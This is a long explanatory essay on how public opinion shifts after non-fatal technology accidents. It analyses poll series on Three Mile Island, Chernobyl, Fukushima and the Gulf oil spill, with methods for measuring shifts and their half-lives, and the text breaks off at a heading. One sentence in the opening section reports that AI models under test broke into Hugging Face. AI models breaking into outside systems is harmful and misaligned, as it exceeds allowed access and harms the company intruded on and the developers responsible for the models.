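# How quickly public opinion on a technology moves after a non-fatal accident

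## What a shift in opinion is and how it is measured

Public opinion on a technology often changes after an accident, and can change even when the accident kills few people or nobody. The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) thought it unlikely that anyone would die from the radiation. They still ranked the accident among the costliest to society in American history, because regulators tightened the rules, reactors around the world ran less and opposition to nuclear power grew.

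Survey researchers have tracked such changes mainly for nuclear power, but also for vaccines, self-driving cars and drones. Artificial intelligence joined the list on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The size, speed and duration of the shift in opinion after such an event affect what governments do next. Evidence about them comes mostly from polls, which are cruder than most readers of headlines assume.

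### Which accidents count

"Non-fatal accident" is a loose term that covers near misses, in which something failed but did no harm, and accidents that did damage without killing anyone. It also has to include accidents with very few deaths, because there would otherwise be few cases to study. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, and pollsters asked Americans about self-driving cars both before and after the crash. Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which a tsunami crippled in March 2011, so that accident is non-fatal only in the narrow sense that the reactors themselves killed almost nobody. The evacuation around the plant killed many more people, most of them elderly, and the earthquake and tsunami killed close to 20,000.

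The 1986 explosion at the Soviet plant at Chernobyl does not count as a non-fatal accident, because it killed about thirty workers and firefighters within months. It also spread contamination across Europe, so it gives some idea, as a contrast, of how opinion behaves when the harm is large and obvious.

People can interpret a near miss in opposite ways. Someone who hears that a reactor almost melted down may conclude that the safety systems worked, or that only luck prevented a catastrophe. Freudenburg (1992) noted in *Nothing Recedes Like Success* that organisations tend to take a close call as proof that current measures work, so they change nothing. The public may also be reassured, in which case a near miss would leave opinion unchanged or even improve it.

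### The terms

The *shift* is the change, in percentage points, in a poll answer from the last reading before an accident to the first reading after it. The earlier reading is the *baseline*. *Drift* is slow change that was happening regardless of the accident, and *rebound* is the return of opinion towards its baseline after a shift.

*Salience* is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues, as distinct from which side they take. Someone can oppose nuclear power for thirty years and rarely think about it. Salience matters to a politician deciding whether to spend a year on a bill, but most polls taken after accidents do not measure it.

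For duration, researchers can borrow the *half-life* from physics: the time it takes for half of a shift to disappear. If a shift fades at a constant proportional rate, then

remaining shift = first shift × 2^(−t/h)

where t is the time since the first reading after the accident and h is the half-life. A ten-point shift with a half-life of six months leaves five points after six months, two and a half after a year, and little more than one after eighteen months. Turned round, the formula gives the half-life from two sizes:

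h = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(first shift ÷ remaining shift)

The formula is useful for comparing cases, but opinion does not always fade this smoothly, and a shift has no half-life while it is still growing. After Chernobyl, for example, Dutch people's estimates of the chance of a catastrophic nuclear accident kept rising until the end of 1987, according to *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (1989).

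### Was the Fukushima shift real?

The best-known American figures for Fukushima come from Pew Research Center's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Rises Amid Japanese Crisis* (2011). Interviewers telephoned 1,004 adults on 17–20 March, within ten days of the tsunami, and asked whether they would favour or oppose the government "promoting the increased use of nuclear power". Pew had been putting that question to fresh samples since 2005, and it went on doing so. The whole run appears in Pew Research Center's *March 2012 Political Survey* (2012):

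| Poll | Favour (%) | Oppose (%) | Don't know (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 39 | 53 | 8 |
| February 2006 | 44 | 49 | 7 |
| February 2008 | 44 | 48 | 8 |
| September 2008 | 50 | 43 | 7 |
| April 2009 | 45 | 48 | 7 |
| February 2010 | 52 | 41 | 7 |
| May 2010 | 45 | 44 | 11 |
| June 2010 | 47 | 47 | 6 |
| October 2010 | 45 | 44 | 11 |
| **March 2011 (after Fukushima)** | 39 | 52 | 8 |
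| November 2011 | 39 | 53 | 8 |
| March 2012 | 44 | 49 | 7 |

The baseline is the October 2010 reading of 45%, so the shift is a fall of six points. Many accounts give eight. The text of Pew's March 2011 report put October support at 47%, with 47% opposed, but those are the June figures, most likely copied from the wrong row. The original release, Pew Research Center's *October 2010 Political Survey* (2010), has 45%. Koch (2011), in *Public Support for Nuclear Power Falls Amid Japan Crisis*, repeated the 47% in USA Today.

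How much of a six-point fall could be chance? Each poll questions a sample, and two samples drawn on the same day would differ a little. For two separate samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is

margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages written as fractions and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents. (A panel, which questions the same people twice, needs a different formula and usually has a smaller margin.) Pew interviewed 2,251 people in October and 1,004 in March, which gives a margin of 3.7 points. With the mistaken 47% and about 1,000 respondents in each poll, the drop would be eight points and the margin 4.3.

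Both margins are too small, because they leave out weighting. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the census on age, education, region and so on, and this makes the result less precise. Pew put the margin on its March poll alone at 4.0 points, where the plain formula gives 3.1. Scaling up the 3.7-point margin on the change by the same factor, about 1.3, gives roughly 4.7. The measured fall in American support for more nuclear power was six points, so the real fall was probably between about one point and about eleven.

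Figures for smaller groups are even less reliable. A fall in support among college graduates from 57% to 44% drew attention at the time, while support among adults under thirty rose from 39% to 41%. Support among Republicans fell eight points, but Pew's margin of error for the 265 Republicans in the March poll alone was 7.5 points.

### How long did it last?

By March 2012 support was back at 44%. If we take the table's figures at face value, one point of the original six-point shift remained after a year, and the formula gives a half-life of 4.6 months.

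The half-life of 4.6 months does not hold up well. It implies that support should have recovered to about 43% by November 2011, but Pew's poll of 1,005 adults that month found 39% (Pew Research Center, 2011). An analyst whose data ended in November would have called the change lasting, while one who looked only at the March poll would have called it a quick rebound. The five-point rise between those two polls has a margin of error of about five points after weighting.

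This uncertainty also affects the half-life. The remaining shift in March 2012 was one point, give or take about four. If the true figure was zero, the effect had disappeared and its half-life could have been a matter of weeks. If it was five, and the first shift was six, the half-life was nearly four years. Pew's polls were too small to show which is right. Pew would have needed about 3,400 people in each poll to reduce the margin on a comparison of two polls to three points, half the original shift.

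Bigger shifts are easier to time. The same Pew surveys asked about offshore oil drilling, and in April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers and started a leak that lasted months. Support for more drilling in American waters was 63% in February, 54% in early May and 44% in mid-June. It rose to 51% in October and 57% the following March. Measured from the June low, nineteen points below February, the October reading gives a half-life of about six months and the March reading gives five and a half, which is unusually close agreement for this field.

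However, the first poll after the explosion showed a fall of only nine points, so the shift as defined above can miss half the movement when an accident lasts for weeks. Pew Research Center also linked the recovery to a surge in petrol prices, so Americans may have been forgetting the spill, or they may have remembered it and wanted cheaper fuel.

### Decay or drift

The petrol-price problem applies to any poll taken some months after an accident. The result combines what remains of the accident's effect with the effect of everything else that has changed opinion since. Two polls, one before the accident and one after, give only the total change, so they cannot show how much of it is due to the accident.

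How much of the effect remained in March 2012, when support was 44%, depends on what support would have been without Fukushima. If it would have risen to 48%, four points of the original six-point effect remained and the half-life was about twenty months. If it would have fallen to 42%, the effect had vanished and support was two points higher than it would have been without the accident. To choose between these estimates, we need to know where opinion was heading before the accident, which takes a series of earlier polls.

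In Pew's run of polls, support for more nuclear power fell seven points between February and May 2010, without a nuclear accident, and six points after Fukushima. The Gulf oil spill began between the February and May polls and may have soured people on energy projects generally, but support had also fallen five points between September 2008 and April 2009, when there was no spill. The nine readings before Fukushima range from 39% to 52% and average about 46%, so the October 2010 baseline of 45% was typical. If Pew had skipped its May, June and October polls, the baseline would have been February's 52% and the measured shift would have been thirteen points.

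Drift that began before an accident can also be mistaken for the accident's effect. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* recounts that opinion on building nuclear plants nearby had turned sharply before the accident, and that a poll shortly afterward found almost no further movement.

### Things that look like a shift

Some apparent shifts come from how somebody asked, counted or compared, and a reader can often spot them.

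The measured size of a shift depends on which answer is tracked, even within one pair of polls. Between October 2010 and March 2011, the share in favour of more nuclear power fell six points, while the share opposed rose eight because some people who had answered "don't know" now had a view. Net support, the share in favour minus the share opposed, fell fourteen points. All three figures are correct, so campaigners can choose the one that best supports their case. The "don't know" share itself fell from 11% to 6% and returned to 11% during 2010, with no accident to explain the changes. It may depend on how hard interviewers press for an answer, and any change in it also changes the share in favour, the share opposed, or both.

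A change in question wording can look like a shift in opinion. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys on AI. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% of respondents chose, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 34% chose good. An analyst who used Pew before an AI incident and Quinnipiac after it would find that public enthusiasm had nearly quadrupled. Pew has also changed its own wording. In 2021 its question began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", but later it said just "artificial intelligence (AI)". Pew reports the results as a single series, in which the ratio of concerned to excited Americans rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026. Most of that rise is surely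 real, but nobody can say exactly how much the new wording added.

Two pollsters can get different results on the same subject in the same month, so switching between them can look like a shift in opinion. Koch compared Pew's 39% support for more nuclear power after Fukushima with the 62% Gallup found in March 2010, which suggests a fall of 23 points. Pew's own polls before and after that Gallup poll found 52% and 45%, so its figures show a smaller fall. Results also depend on how pollsters find respondents. Roser excluded polls whose respondents sign themselves up, citing one in which 20% of Americans under thirty agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

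Other polls ask people to report their own change of mind. In the days after the tsunami, 58% of Americans said they were now less supportive of expanding nuclear power, according to Mother Jones (2011). Civil Society Institute's *After Fukushima* (2011) reports that the research firm ORC International ran the poll for an advocacy group on 15–16 March, with 814 respondents. The 58% is much larger than Pew's six points, but the two figures do not strictly conflict, because both opponents and supporters can become "less supportive" without changing sides. Also, asking people in the middle of a crisis whether it has affected them encourages them to say yes. The same survey found 53% in favour of a moratorium on new reactors if efficiency and renewables could meet near-term demand, so it did not measure support for an unconditional moratorium.

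### Accidents nobody polled

Measuring a shift in opinion requires polls from before and after the accident. Pollsters ask only about accidents that are in the news, and they have a baseline only if they were already asking about the technology, which usually means it was already controversial. The published record therefore leans towards accidents with large effects.

The size of the bias is unknown, but a hypothetical case shows how large it could be. Suppose ten accidents happen, of which eight have no effect on opinion and two shift it by ten points. If pollsters follow only those two, the average shift in the literature is ten points, while the true average is two. Sampling error makes the bias worse. With about 1,000 people in each poll and ordinary weighting, a shift has to reach five or six points to exceed the margin of error. An accident that shifts opinion by three points will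 therefore tend to look as if it had no effect worth reporting or, when chance inflates the result, an effect about twice its real size.

In the quiet cases, a society plays down a real danger, a process Kasperson and colleagues called attenuation. Their examples were indoor radon, smoking, and driving without a seat belt, all of which kill far more people than American reactors have. Tracking polls are the best available way to measure opinion in such cases, because one organisation repeats them at regular intervals regardless of the news. They exist for only a few technologies.

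### What researchers expect

Theories differ on how much an accident should change opinion and how long the change should last. The psychologist Wouter Poortinga listed the main ones for nuclear power in a lecture after Fukushima, and his *Nuclear Accidents and Public Opinion* is a convenient introduction.

The simplest pattern is *quick rebound*, which Poortinga credits to de Boer and Catsburg (1988). Opinion jumps after an accident, sometimes by a lot, but the shift has a half-life of months and a later reading is back at the baseline. Poortinga thought British opinion after Fukushima fitted this pattern, if the accident had any effect there at all.

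The opposing view is *lasting change*, in which an accident moves opinion to a new level and it stays there. Poortinga traces this view to work that the sociologist Eugene Rosa published with a co-author in 1994. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, American support for nuclear power had declined from its early heights but remained well above 50% until Three Mile Island. On this view, the half-life of a shift is too long to be a useful measure, and the shift may look modest at first but does not reverse. The clearest example is Chernobyl, the contrast case. Dutch election surveys from before and after the accident show that opinion swung sharply against new plants and stayed there for about a decade, according to Good Authority's *Nuclear Accidents and Support for Nuclear Power*. It is less clear whether an accident with one death or none can have the same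 effect.

The term *fading vigilance* comes from Freudenburg, who used it to describe organisations, though people often use it for other purposes. In his diagram, attention to safety jumps after an accident and then declines until the next one, because staff get bored, safety spending looks like waste when nothing goes wrong, and departments start to protect their own budgets. His main case was the tanker Exxon Valdez, which ran aground in Alaska in 1989 after more than 8,000 tanker passages without a catastrophe, and after the Coast Guard had cut its local radar staff from 60 to 36. Poortinga's list applies the idea to the public, as attention that lessens with time. In that form, it predicts a saw-tooth pattern in which attention jumps at each accident and then declines slowly over years, even without reassuring news. The decline resembles a rebound but is much slower, and another accident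 interrupts it.

None of these three explains why one accident moves opinion more than another. The psychologist Paul Slovic explained the difference by arguing that people treat an accident as a *signal*. Kasperson and colleagues, Slovic among them, compared a train wreck with a small mishap in a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory. The wreck may kill many people and cause little public concern because everyone understands trains, while the mishap may kill nobody and alarm the whole country if people take it to mean that the experts do not understand the danger or cannot control it and that worse is coming. The size of the shift should then depend on how new and poorly understood the technology is, and hardly at all on the number of deaths. The account is less clear about how long the shift lasts. It seems to imply that opinion stays changed as long as people hold the frightening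 interpretation, and that a second, similar accident moves opinion less because people learn less from it.

But people interpret the same accident differently. Poortinga cites a study by Eiser and colleagues (1989) in which supporters of nuclear power attributed Chernobyl to particular circumstances, while opponents saw it as proof that the technology was unsafe and became more hostile to it. If that is typical, an accident can move supporters and opponents further apart while barely changing average opinion, and comparing averages before and after would miss the shift.

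The *social amplification of risk* is the broader framework that Kasperson and colleagues built around signals. News media, activists, officials, scientists and groups of friends pass on information about an accident, and each can amplify or weaken it. Heavy coverage can amplify it whatever the content, as can public disputes between experts, dramatic detail and loaded imagery. The effects can also spread beyond those directly involved. In one of their examples, Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of a contaminated cheese, and sales of that cheese fell by more than a quarter worldwide, including for French producers who had nothing to do with the contamination. The framework therefore implies that a shift in opinion should be larger where coverage is heavier, can spread to related technologies and companies, and should last longer where the accident has led to new rules or a stigma. Kasperson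 and colleagues also repeated the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them, which suggests that opinion recovers slowly. The framework's weakness is that it can explain nearly any result after the fact, since a big reaction counts as amplification and a small one as attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict anything.

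The economist Anthony Downs described how public attention rises and falls in his 1972 *issue-attention cycle*. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists its five stages: a problem that exists but interests few people, alarmed discovery and enthusiasm for solving it, a realisation of what solving it would cost, a gradual loss of interest, and a last stage in which the public has moved on. An accident can trigger the alarm, which is roughly what political scientists mean by a *focusing event*. Downs's cycle predicts a large, fast rise in salience and then a decline that happens without deliberate effort, though later critics pointed out that a new agency or law can sustain attention. It does not predict which side people will take. Someone can turn against a technology permanently and still stop caring about it within a year, so Rosa and Downs could both be right about the same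 accident. Polls that ask only "favour or oppose" would then measure only the change Rosa described.

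## Three Mile Island: polls repeated over years

On 28 March 1979 a series of failures cut off the cooling water to a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The top half of the core collapsed and melted, and contaminated water escaped into a nearby building and released radioactive gases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*. Many residents left the area. The accident caused no known deaths.

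The polling firms Harris and Cambridge Reports had been asking Americans since the mid-1970s whether they favoured or opposed building more nuclear power plants, and both kept asking after the accident. *Nuclear Power and the Public* (Rankin, Melber and colleagues, 1981), which compiled some 230 surveys for the US Department of Energy, includes both series.

### Building more plants

In this selection from the two series, the first figure is the percentage in favour and the second is the percentage opposed. The rest were unsure.

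| Date | Harris | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| March 1975 | 63 / 19 | |
| July 1976 | 61 / 22 | 49 / 33 |
| August–September 1978 | 57 / 31 | 52 / 29 |
| March 1979 | | 50 / 32 |
| **April 1979, first poll after the accident** | 52 / 42 | |
| April 1979, third poll | 44 / 43 | |
| June 1979 | | 39 / 44 |
| August 1979 | 56 / 37 | |
| September 1979 | 50 / 40 | 46 / 38 |
| November 1979 | 42 / 47 | |
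| December 1979 | 48 / 40 | 45 / 40 |
| March 1980 | | 41 / 42 |
| September 1980 | 51 / 40 | 49 / 35 |
| March 1981 | 47 / 42 | 46 / 39 |
| June 1981 | | 44 / 42 |

In Harris's polls, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than three to one in March 1975 and by nearly two to one in the last poll before the accident. Rankin and colleagues date the last poll to August 1978 and Resources dates it to October, but both report a 26-point lead. Cambridge usually found a narrower lead before the accident. Its polls provide a better baseline because it had also polled in the month of the accident.

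Cambridge's polls showed support falling 11 points, from 50% to 39%, with a margin of error of four or five points. Harris's first poll after the accident showed a drop of only five points, from 57% to 52%. Two more Harris polls in April found support at 47% and then 44%, a total drop of 13 points, but in May it was back at 52%. Harris did some of its polls by telephone and some face to face, so part of this variation may come from the method.

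No single half-life describes the Cambridge series. Opinion rebounded quickly at first, and the September 1979 reading, only four points below the March baseline, gives a half-life of two months. The estimated half-life is 31 months from the March 1980 reading, four from September 1980, and 27 from June 1981.

Support averaged 51% in the 18 Cambridge polls before the accident, dropped to 39% in June 1979, and then averaged 45% in the eight polls from September 1979 to June 1981. About half of the drop disappeared within six months of the accident, and the other half remained two years later. Rankin and colleagues found no trend in either direction in the later polls. The figures fit a combination of quick rebound and lasting change better than either pattern alone.

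Support dipped again in the autumn, after the Kemeny Commission, which President Carter had appointed to investigate the accident, published its report at the end of October 1979. Harris's polls showed 50% support in September, 42% in November and 51% by January. Without any new accident, the report lowered support by eight points, more than the accident itself had in Harris's first April poll, but the effect was gone in about two months.

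Support can dip without an obvious cause. Harris found only 44% support for nuclear power in April 1976, and 61% three months later. The pollster Mark Schulman blamed bad news: three engineers had left General Electric's reactor division to join the campaign against nuclear power, a Vermont plant had closed because of a safety flaw, and a government safety engineer had resigned in protest. Cambridge also polled in April and found nothing unusual. Rankin and colleagues suspected a sampling fluke. If the accident had happened in May 1976, Harris's first poll afterwards might well have shown support rising.

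### Was opinion already turning?

Resources reported that opposition had been growing in the months before the accident, while Rankin and colleagues found no significant trend in either series. These findings conflict less than they appear to. Opposition in Cambridge's polls rose from 26% in June 1978 to 32% in March 1979, but 26% was the lowest figure Cambridge ever recorded, and opposition had been 34% or 35% in 1975 and 1976. Harris had taken only six polls before the accident, too few for a statistical test to detect anything but a steep trend. Opposition in those six rose from 19% to 31% over more than three years, or three to four points a year. It rose 11 points in the months between the last poll before the accident and the first poll after it, and the earlier trend can account for two or three of those points.

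### A plant nearby

Support for having a nuclear plant nearby had been falling for years before the accident. One sponsor paid three research firms in turn to ask whether a new nuclear plant in the respondent's area would be all right. The share who said yes fell from 57% in 1971 to 55% in 1975, 43% in August 1978 and 28% in June 1980, while opposition rose from 25% to 63%.

Support was already falling by four points a year between 1975 and 1978, before the accident. At that rate it would have fallen about seven points between August 1978 and June 1980, but it fell 15. The accident may explain the other eight points, but the sponsor also changed research firms after the 1978 poll, so some of the eight may come from the new firm's methods.

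Harris asked about a plant within five miles of the respondent's community and found 55% opposed in October 1978 and 56% in January 1980. Gallup asked a similar question and found 45% opposed in June 1976 and 60% in April 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Gallup's polls were almost three years apart, and Harris's October 1978 result suggests that most of the 15-point rise between them came before the accident.

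Four months after the meltdown, a survey of the Harrisburg area found that 30% of households within five miles of the plant had considered moving, compared with 3% of households more than 40 miles away.

### Closing existing plants

Only a minority of Americans wanted to shut nuclear plants down, both before and after the accident. In 1973, 19% agreed with the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader that all nuclear plants were unsafe and should close immediately. In April 1979, support for closing plants was 25% in a Gallup poll and 15% in a Harris poll, which asked about closing them permanently and building no more. In a Cambridge poll, 23% agreed and 60% disagreed, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, which draws on the Roper Center's archive. Five University of Michigan polls through 1980 found support between 13% and 17%.

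Support for a milder remedy changed much more. Gallup asked whether nuclear plants were safe enough or should cut back operations until stricter rules were in force. The share who wanted a cutback rose from 40% in 1976 to 66% in April 1979, then fell to 55% in January 1980.

Respondents to the Michigan polls could also choose between building more plants, running only the existing ones, and closing them all. In January 1980, 32% wanted more plants, 45% wanted to keep only the existing ones and 15% wanted to close them all. Most people who opposed new plants were apparently content to leave the old ones running, so opposition to building more did not necessarily mean opposition to nuclear power in general.

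### Whose minds changed?

In a Cambridge poll after the accident, 42% of Americans said it had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and the same share said it had not affected their opinion. Yet support for nuclear power, as measured by Cambridge's regular question, fell by 11 points. As in the similar poll after Fukushima, people could become less inclined to support nuclear power without changing sides.

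Each repeated poll samples different people, so the series shows the net change in support but not who changed their minds. An 11-point fall could mean that 11% of the public withdrew their support and nobody became a supporter, or that 20% withdrew it and 9% became supporters. Larger samples would not distinguish these cases; only a panel, which interviews the same people each time, could do so.

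Opposition grew more than support shrank. In Harris's series, the average share opposed was 16 points higher after the accident than before, while the average share in favour was only seven points lower. The difference came from the undecided, whose share fell from 17% to 9%. Cambridge's polls showed the same pattern, but weaker. The accident seems to have led undecided people to form a view, usually a negative one.

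Women reacted much more strongly than men. Both became more hostile to nuclear power after the accident, but Rankin and colleagues found that men's opinions had almost returned to their earlier level two years later, while women's had not. The half of the shift that lasted was therefore largely among women.

People's ratings of safety hardly moved. In Harris polls, the share who called nuclear plants "very safe" or "somewhat safe" was 64% in October 1978 and 67% the week after the accident. *Resources* suggested that some people had found the accident reassuring, as near misses can be. But in a poll by CBS News and the New York Times, 50% thought that more accidents like it were likely, and 37% called it a freak accident.

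### What pushed support down

According to the review in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, supporters still outnumbered opponents. They led in 20 of the 24 polls that Harris and Cambridge took between the accident and June 1981, while opponents led in three and one was a tie. The claim in an abstract of the article that support "did not erode" is wrong by the article's own figures, since supporters' lead in the Harris polls shrank from 26 points to 12 by January 1980.

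Ann Bisconti, a pollster who has worked for the nuclear industry since the 1980s, puts the fall much later. In *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (2021), she argued that support for building more plants took three years to drop. In 1979 the Iranian revolution had set off an energy crisis, and Americans thought they needed nuclear power. By 1982 the public was no longer focused on energy or saw a need for new plants, and support fell.

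The timing conflicts with Cambridge's polls, in which support fell 11 points in three months and stayed below its pre-accident average for the next two years. Support may well have fallen again around 1982.

Her explanation for the later decline can be tested against polls on energy shortages. The Roper Organization regularly asked how likely a severe shortage was in the coming year, and Bolsen and Cook's *Public Opinion on Energy Policy, 1974-2006* reprints the answers. The share who thought a shortage likely rose from 53% in July 1978 to 79% in July 1979, then fell to 72% in spring 1980, 51% in March 1981, 45% in March 1982 and 39% in March 1983. Between spring 1980 and March 1981, Cambridge's figure for support rose from 41% to 46%, and Harris's was 47% at both ends. If worry about energy were all that held support up, support should have fallen fastest in that period, when worry fell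 by 21 points.

In both July 1978 and March 1981, a little over half the public expected an energy shortage. Between those dates, support for new nuclear plants fell from about 52% to 46% in Cambridge's polls and from 57% to 47% in Harris's, and opposition rose by ten points or more in both. Since worry about energy was about the same on both dates, something else caused the drop. The accident is the obvious candidate, although plenty else happened in those almost three years.

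The energy crisis probably also hid part of the accident's effect. Americans were short of petrol in the spring and summer of 1979, and they repeatedly told pollsters that energy was the country's biggest problem after inflation. When Gallup asked that April whether nuclear plants or the energy shortage that might follow from eliminating them was the greater risk, 56% chose the shortage and 31% the plants. Rankin and colleagues found that people's beliefs about whether nuclear power would free the country from Arab oil predicted their willingness to live near a plant almost as well as their beliefs about safety did. Support might have fallen by more than 11 points if oil had been cheap and plentiful.

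*The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant that comes close to a meltdown, opened 12 days before the accident. One of its characters warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. Nobody can separate the film's effect from the accident's, because there was no time to poll in between. Cambridge's March poll may reflect some of the film's effect. Support was three points lower than in December and opposition three points higher, but both changes were well within the margin of error. The film could have reached only a fraction of the public in two weeks, whereas 96% of Americans had heard of Three Mile Island by April. It more likely added to the accident's effect, by giving reporters and viewers a ready-made picture of what a meltdown might do, than moved opinion much by itself.

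The sociologist Eugene Rosa had a different explanation for the early 1980s. He told IEEE Spectrum that opinion was about evenly divided after Three Mile Island, and that opposition then grew strongly, with much of the growth correlated with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe. The timing fits, since NATO decided on new missiles in December 1979 and the first arrived in late 1983. But it fits the decline in energy worries equally well, and two things that both change over the same four years will correlate whether or not one causes the other.

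Polls repeated every three months can date a change closely enough to rule out the idea that opinion did not change until 1982. They are much worse at separating overlapping causes. To test Rosa's account, a pollster would have had to ask the same people about missiles and power plants and see whether those who grew alarmed about missiles turned against power plants.

### Reactions in other countries

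A companion article in Resources reports that 97% of the French and 82% of the Japanese had heard of the accident, and that 82% of West Germans claimed to have followed the news of it closely. Opposition to nuclear power rose considerably in Canada and Sweden, hardly changed in Japan and West Germany, and either fell or stayed the same in France.

In France, 76% called the accident serious or catastrophic, and only 13% thought the country was immune. Resources' best guess was that French opposition had been declining since 1977 and that the accident did not stop the decline. Comparisons between countries are rough because the questions and the gaps between polls differed, but they suggest that heavy coverage and alarm are not enough to turn a country against a technology.

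### Chernobyl

Unlike the accident at Three Mile Island, the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 killed people, but its effect on American opinion is hard to determine.

The evidence for a large effect comes from polls taken soon afterwards. According to HuffPost, 62% of Americans now opposed building more plants, the first time a majority had done so, and the change lasted. In Gallup's June 1986 poll, 73% opposed a plant in their area, up from 60% in April 1979, and the share who wanted existing plants to cut back returned to 66%. Rosa wrote in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* that Three Mile Island had left Americans ambivalent and that Chernobyl "crystallized opposition".

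Bisconti disagrees. In her polls, favourable views of nuclear energy dipped slightly after Chernobyl but had risen again by autumn, and confidence in the safety of American plants increased. IEEE Spectrum also paraphrases Rosa as saying that Chernobyl made little difference, which contradicts what he himself wrote at about the same time.

Gallup's previous reading on local plants was seven years old, and HuffPost gives no reading from just before the explosion to compare with its 62%. If opposition had been growing strongly since the early 1980s, as Rosa told IEEE Spectrum, much of that majority may have existed before April 1986. Bisconti's polls have a close baseline, but they asked about using nuclear energy as one source of electricity, which gets more support than building new plants, and she had a part in the industry's response. Within a week of the explosion, the industry was running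 newspaper advertisements explaining that American reactors, unlike the Soviet one, stood inside thick containment buildings. By May, 66% of Americans recalled hearing about differences between Soviet and American plants.

That figure fits Slovic's idea that people respond to what an accident signals about the future. If Americans took Chernobyl as evidence about Soviet engineering, they would have learned little from it about their local nuclear plant, however many people the accident killed. Three Mile Island, by contrast, was an American plant of a type in use around the country. A fatal accident abroad may have moved American opinion less than a non-fatal one at home, though the polls are too sparse to prove it.

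Even after Chernobyl, Americans who opposed building more nuclear plants were divided over closing the existing ones, with 47% wanting to keep them running and 45% wanting to shut them down.

### From 1989 to 2026

In 1989, ten years after Three Mile Island, the Associated Press found that 55% of Americans supported using nuclear power to produce electricity. In March 1999 it found 45%. Opposition stayed at about a third, while "don't know" answers doubled to about a quarter. There had been no new accident to explain the change. No company had ordered a reactor in the United States since 1978, and people had perhaps stopped thinking about the subject. Half the respondents still thought a serious accident at an American plant was likely, the same share as in 1989.

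Another national poll in the same month, cited by Rosa, asked about building more plants and found 26% in favour and 60% opposed. Polls taken within a few weeks of each other therefore showed either a clear lead for nuclear power or a large deficit, depending on the question. Long-run comparisons also need to keep the three versions of the question separate. As before, the table gives the share in favour first, then the share opposed.

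| Year | Build more plants | Use nuclear power | Build one in my area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 49 / 33 | | 42 / 45 |
| 1979 | 39 / 44 | | 33 / 60 |
| 1986 | 62 opposed | 34 / 49 | 23 / 73 |
| 1999 | 26 / 60 | 45 / 31 | |
| 2001 | 37 / 60 | 46 / 48 | 34 / 63 |
| 2005 | 34 / 64 | 54 / 43 | 35 / 63 |
| 2025 | 59 in favour | 61 / 35 | |
| 2026 | | | 45 / 53 |

Gallup supplied every figure in the last column and all but the 1999 figure in the middle column, though it worded the 1986 question differently. The first column comes from several pollsters, so it is safest to read it only for broad direction: Cambridge up to 1979, then the polls that HuffPost and Rosa cite, then ABC News with the Washington Post, then Pew. Pew's question also mentioned generating electricity, and Bolsen and Cook noticed that opposition falls when a question states a purpose for the plants.

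Support for using nuclear power recovered in the 2000s and reached 62% in Gallup's 2010 poll. It fell in the years after Fukushima and has since risen again. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* reports 61% support in March 2025, one point short of the 2010 record. In Pew's polls, support for more plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear power expansion sees bipartisan support in Pew survey* (2025).

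Industry polls find more support for nuclear power than Gallup does. Bisconti's *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* found 72% in favour, compared with 61% in Gallup's poll, which used almost the same wording. Bisconti draws respondents from a commercial online panel and reports almost nobody as undecided, while Gallup telephones a random sample. The gap was similar in 2010, when Bisconti found 74% and Gallup 62%, so both polls show support falling by one or two points in 15 years.

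In May 2026 Bisconti's figure reached a record 77%. Bisconti (2026), in *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey*, links this to worry about energy, which 86% of respondents called a serious problem. A conflict with Iran had upset the oil market, as in 1979, and Pew Research Center (2026) noted higher petrol prices in March. This supports Bisconti's claim that people like nuclear power more when energy is short, the part of the argument that held up best for 1979. But Pew's 16-point rise came before the conflict, so the shortage cannot fully explain the growth in support.

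Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans want the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, the most since the question was first asked in 2013. It also found that 53% oppose a nuclear plant in their area, compared with 55% in a Harris poll from October 1978, five months before the accident. Women are still more opposed than men, at 67% against 38%.

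## Fukushima: surveys that returned to the same people or places

Survey teams in Germany, Switzerland and the United States had already interviewed people about nuclear power or the environment when reactors melted down in Japan in March 2011. They could interview the same people again and see who had changed their minds, which was not possible with the polls taken after Three Mile Island. In China, researchers returned to the same city and asked the same questions.

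### The accident and the tsunami

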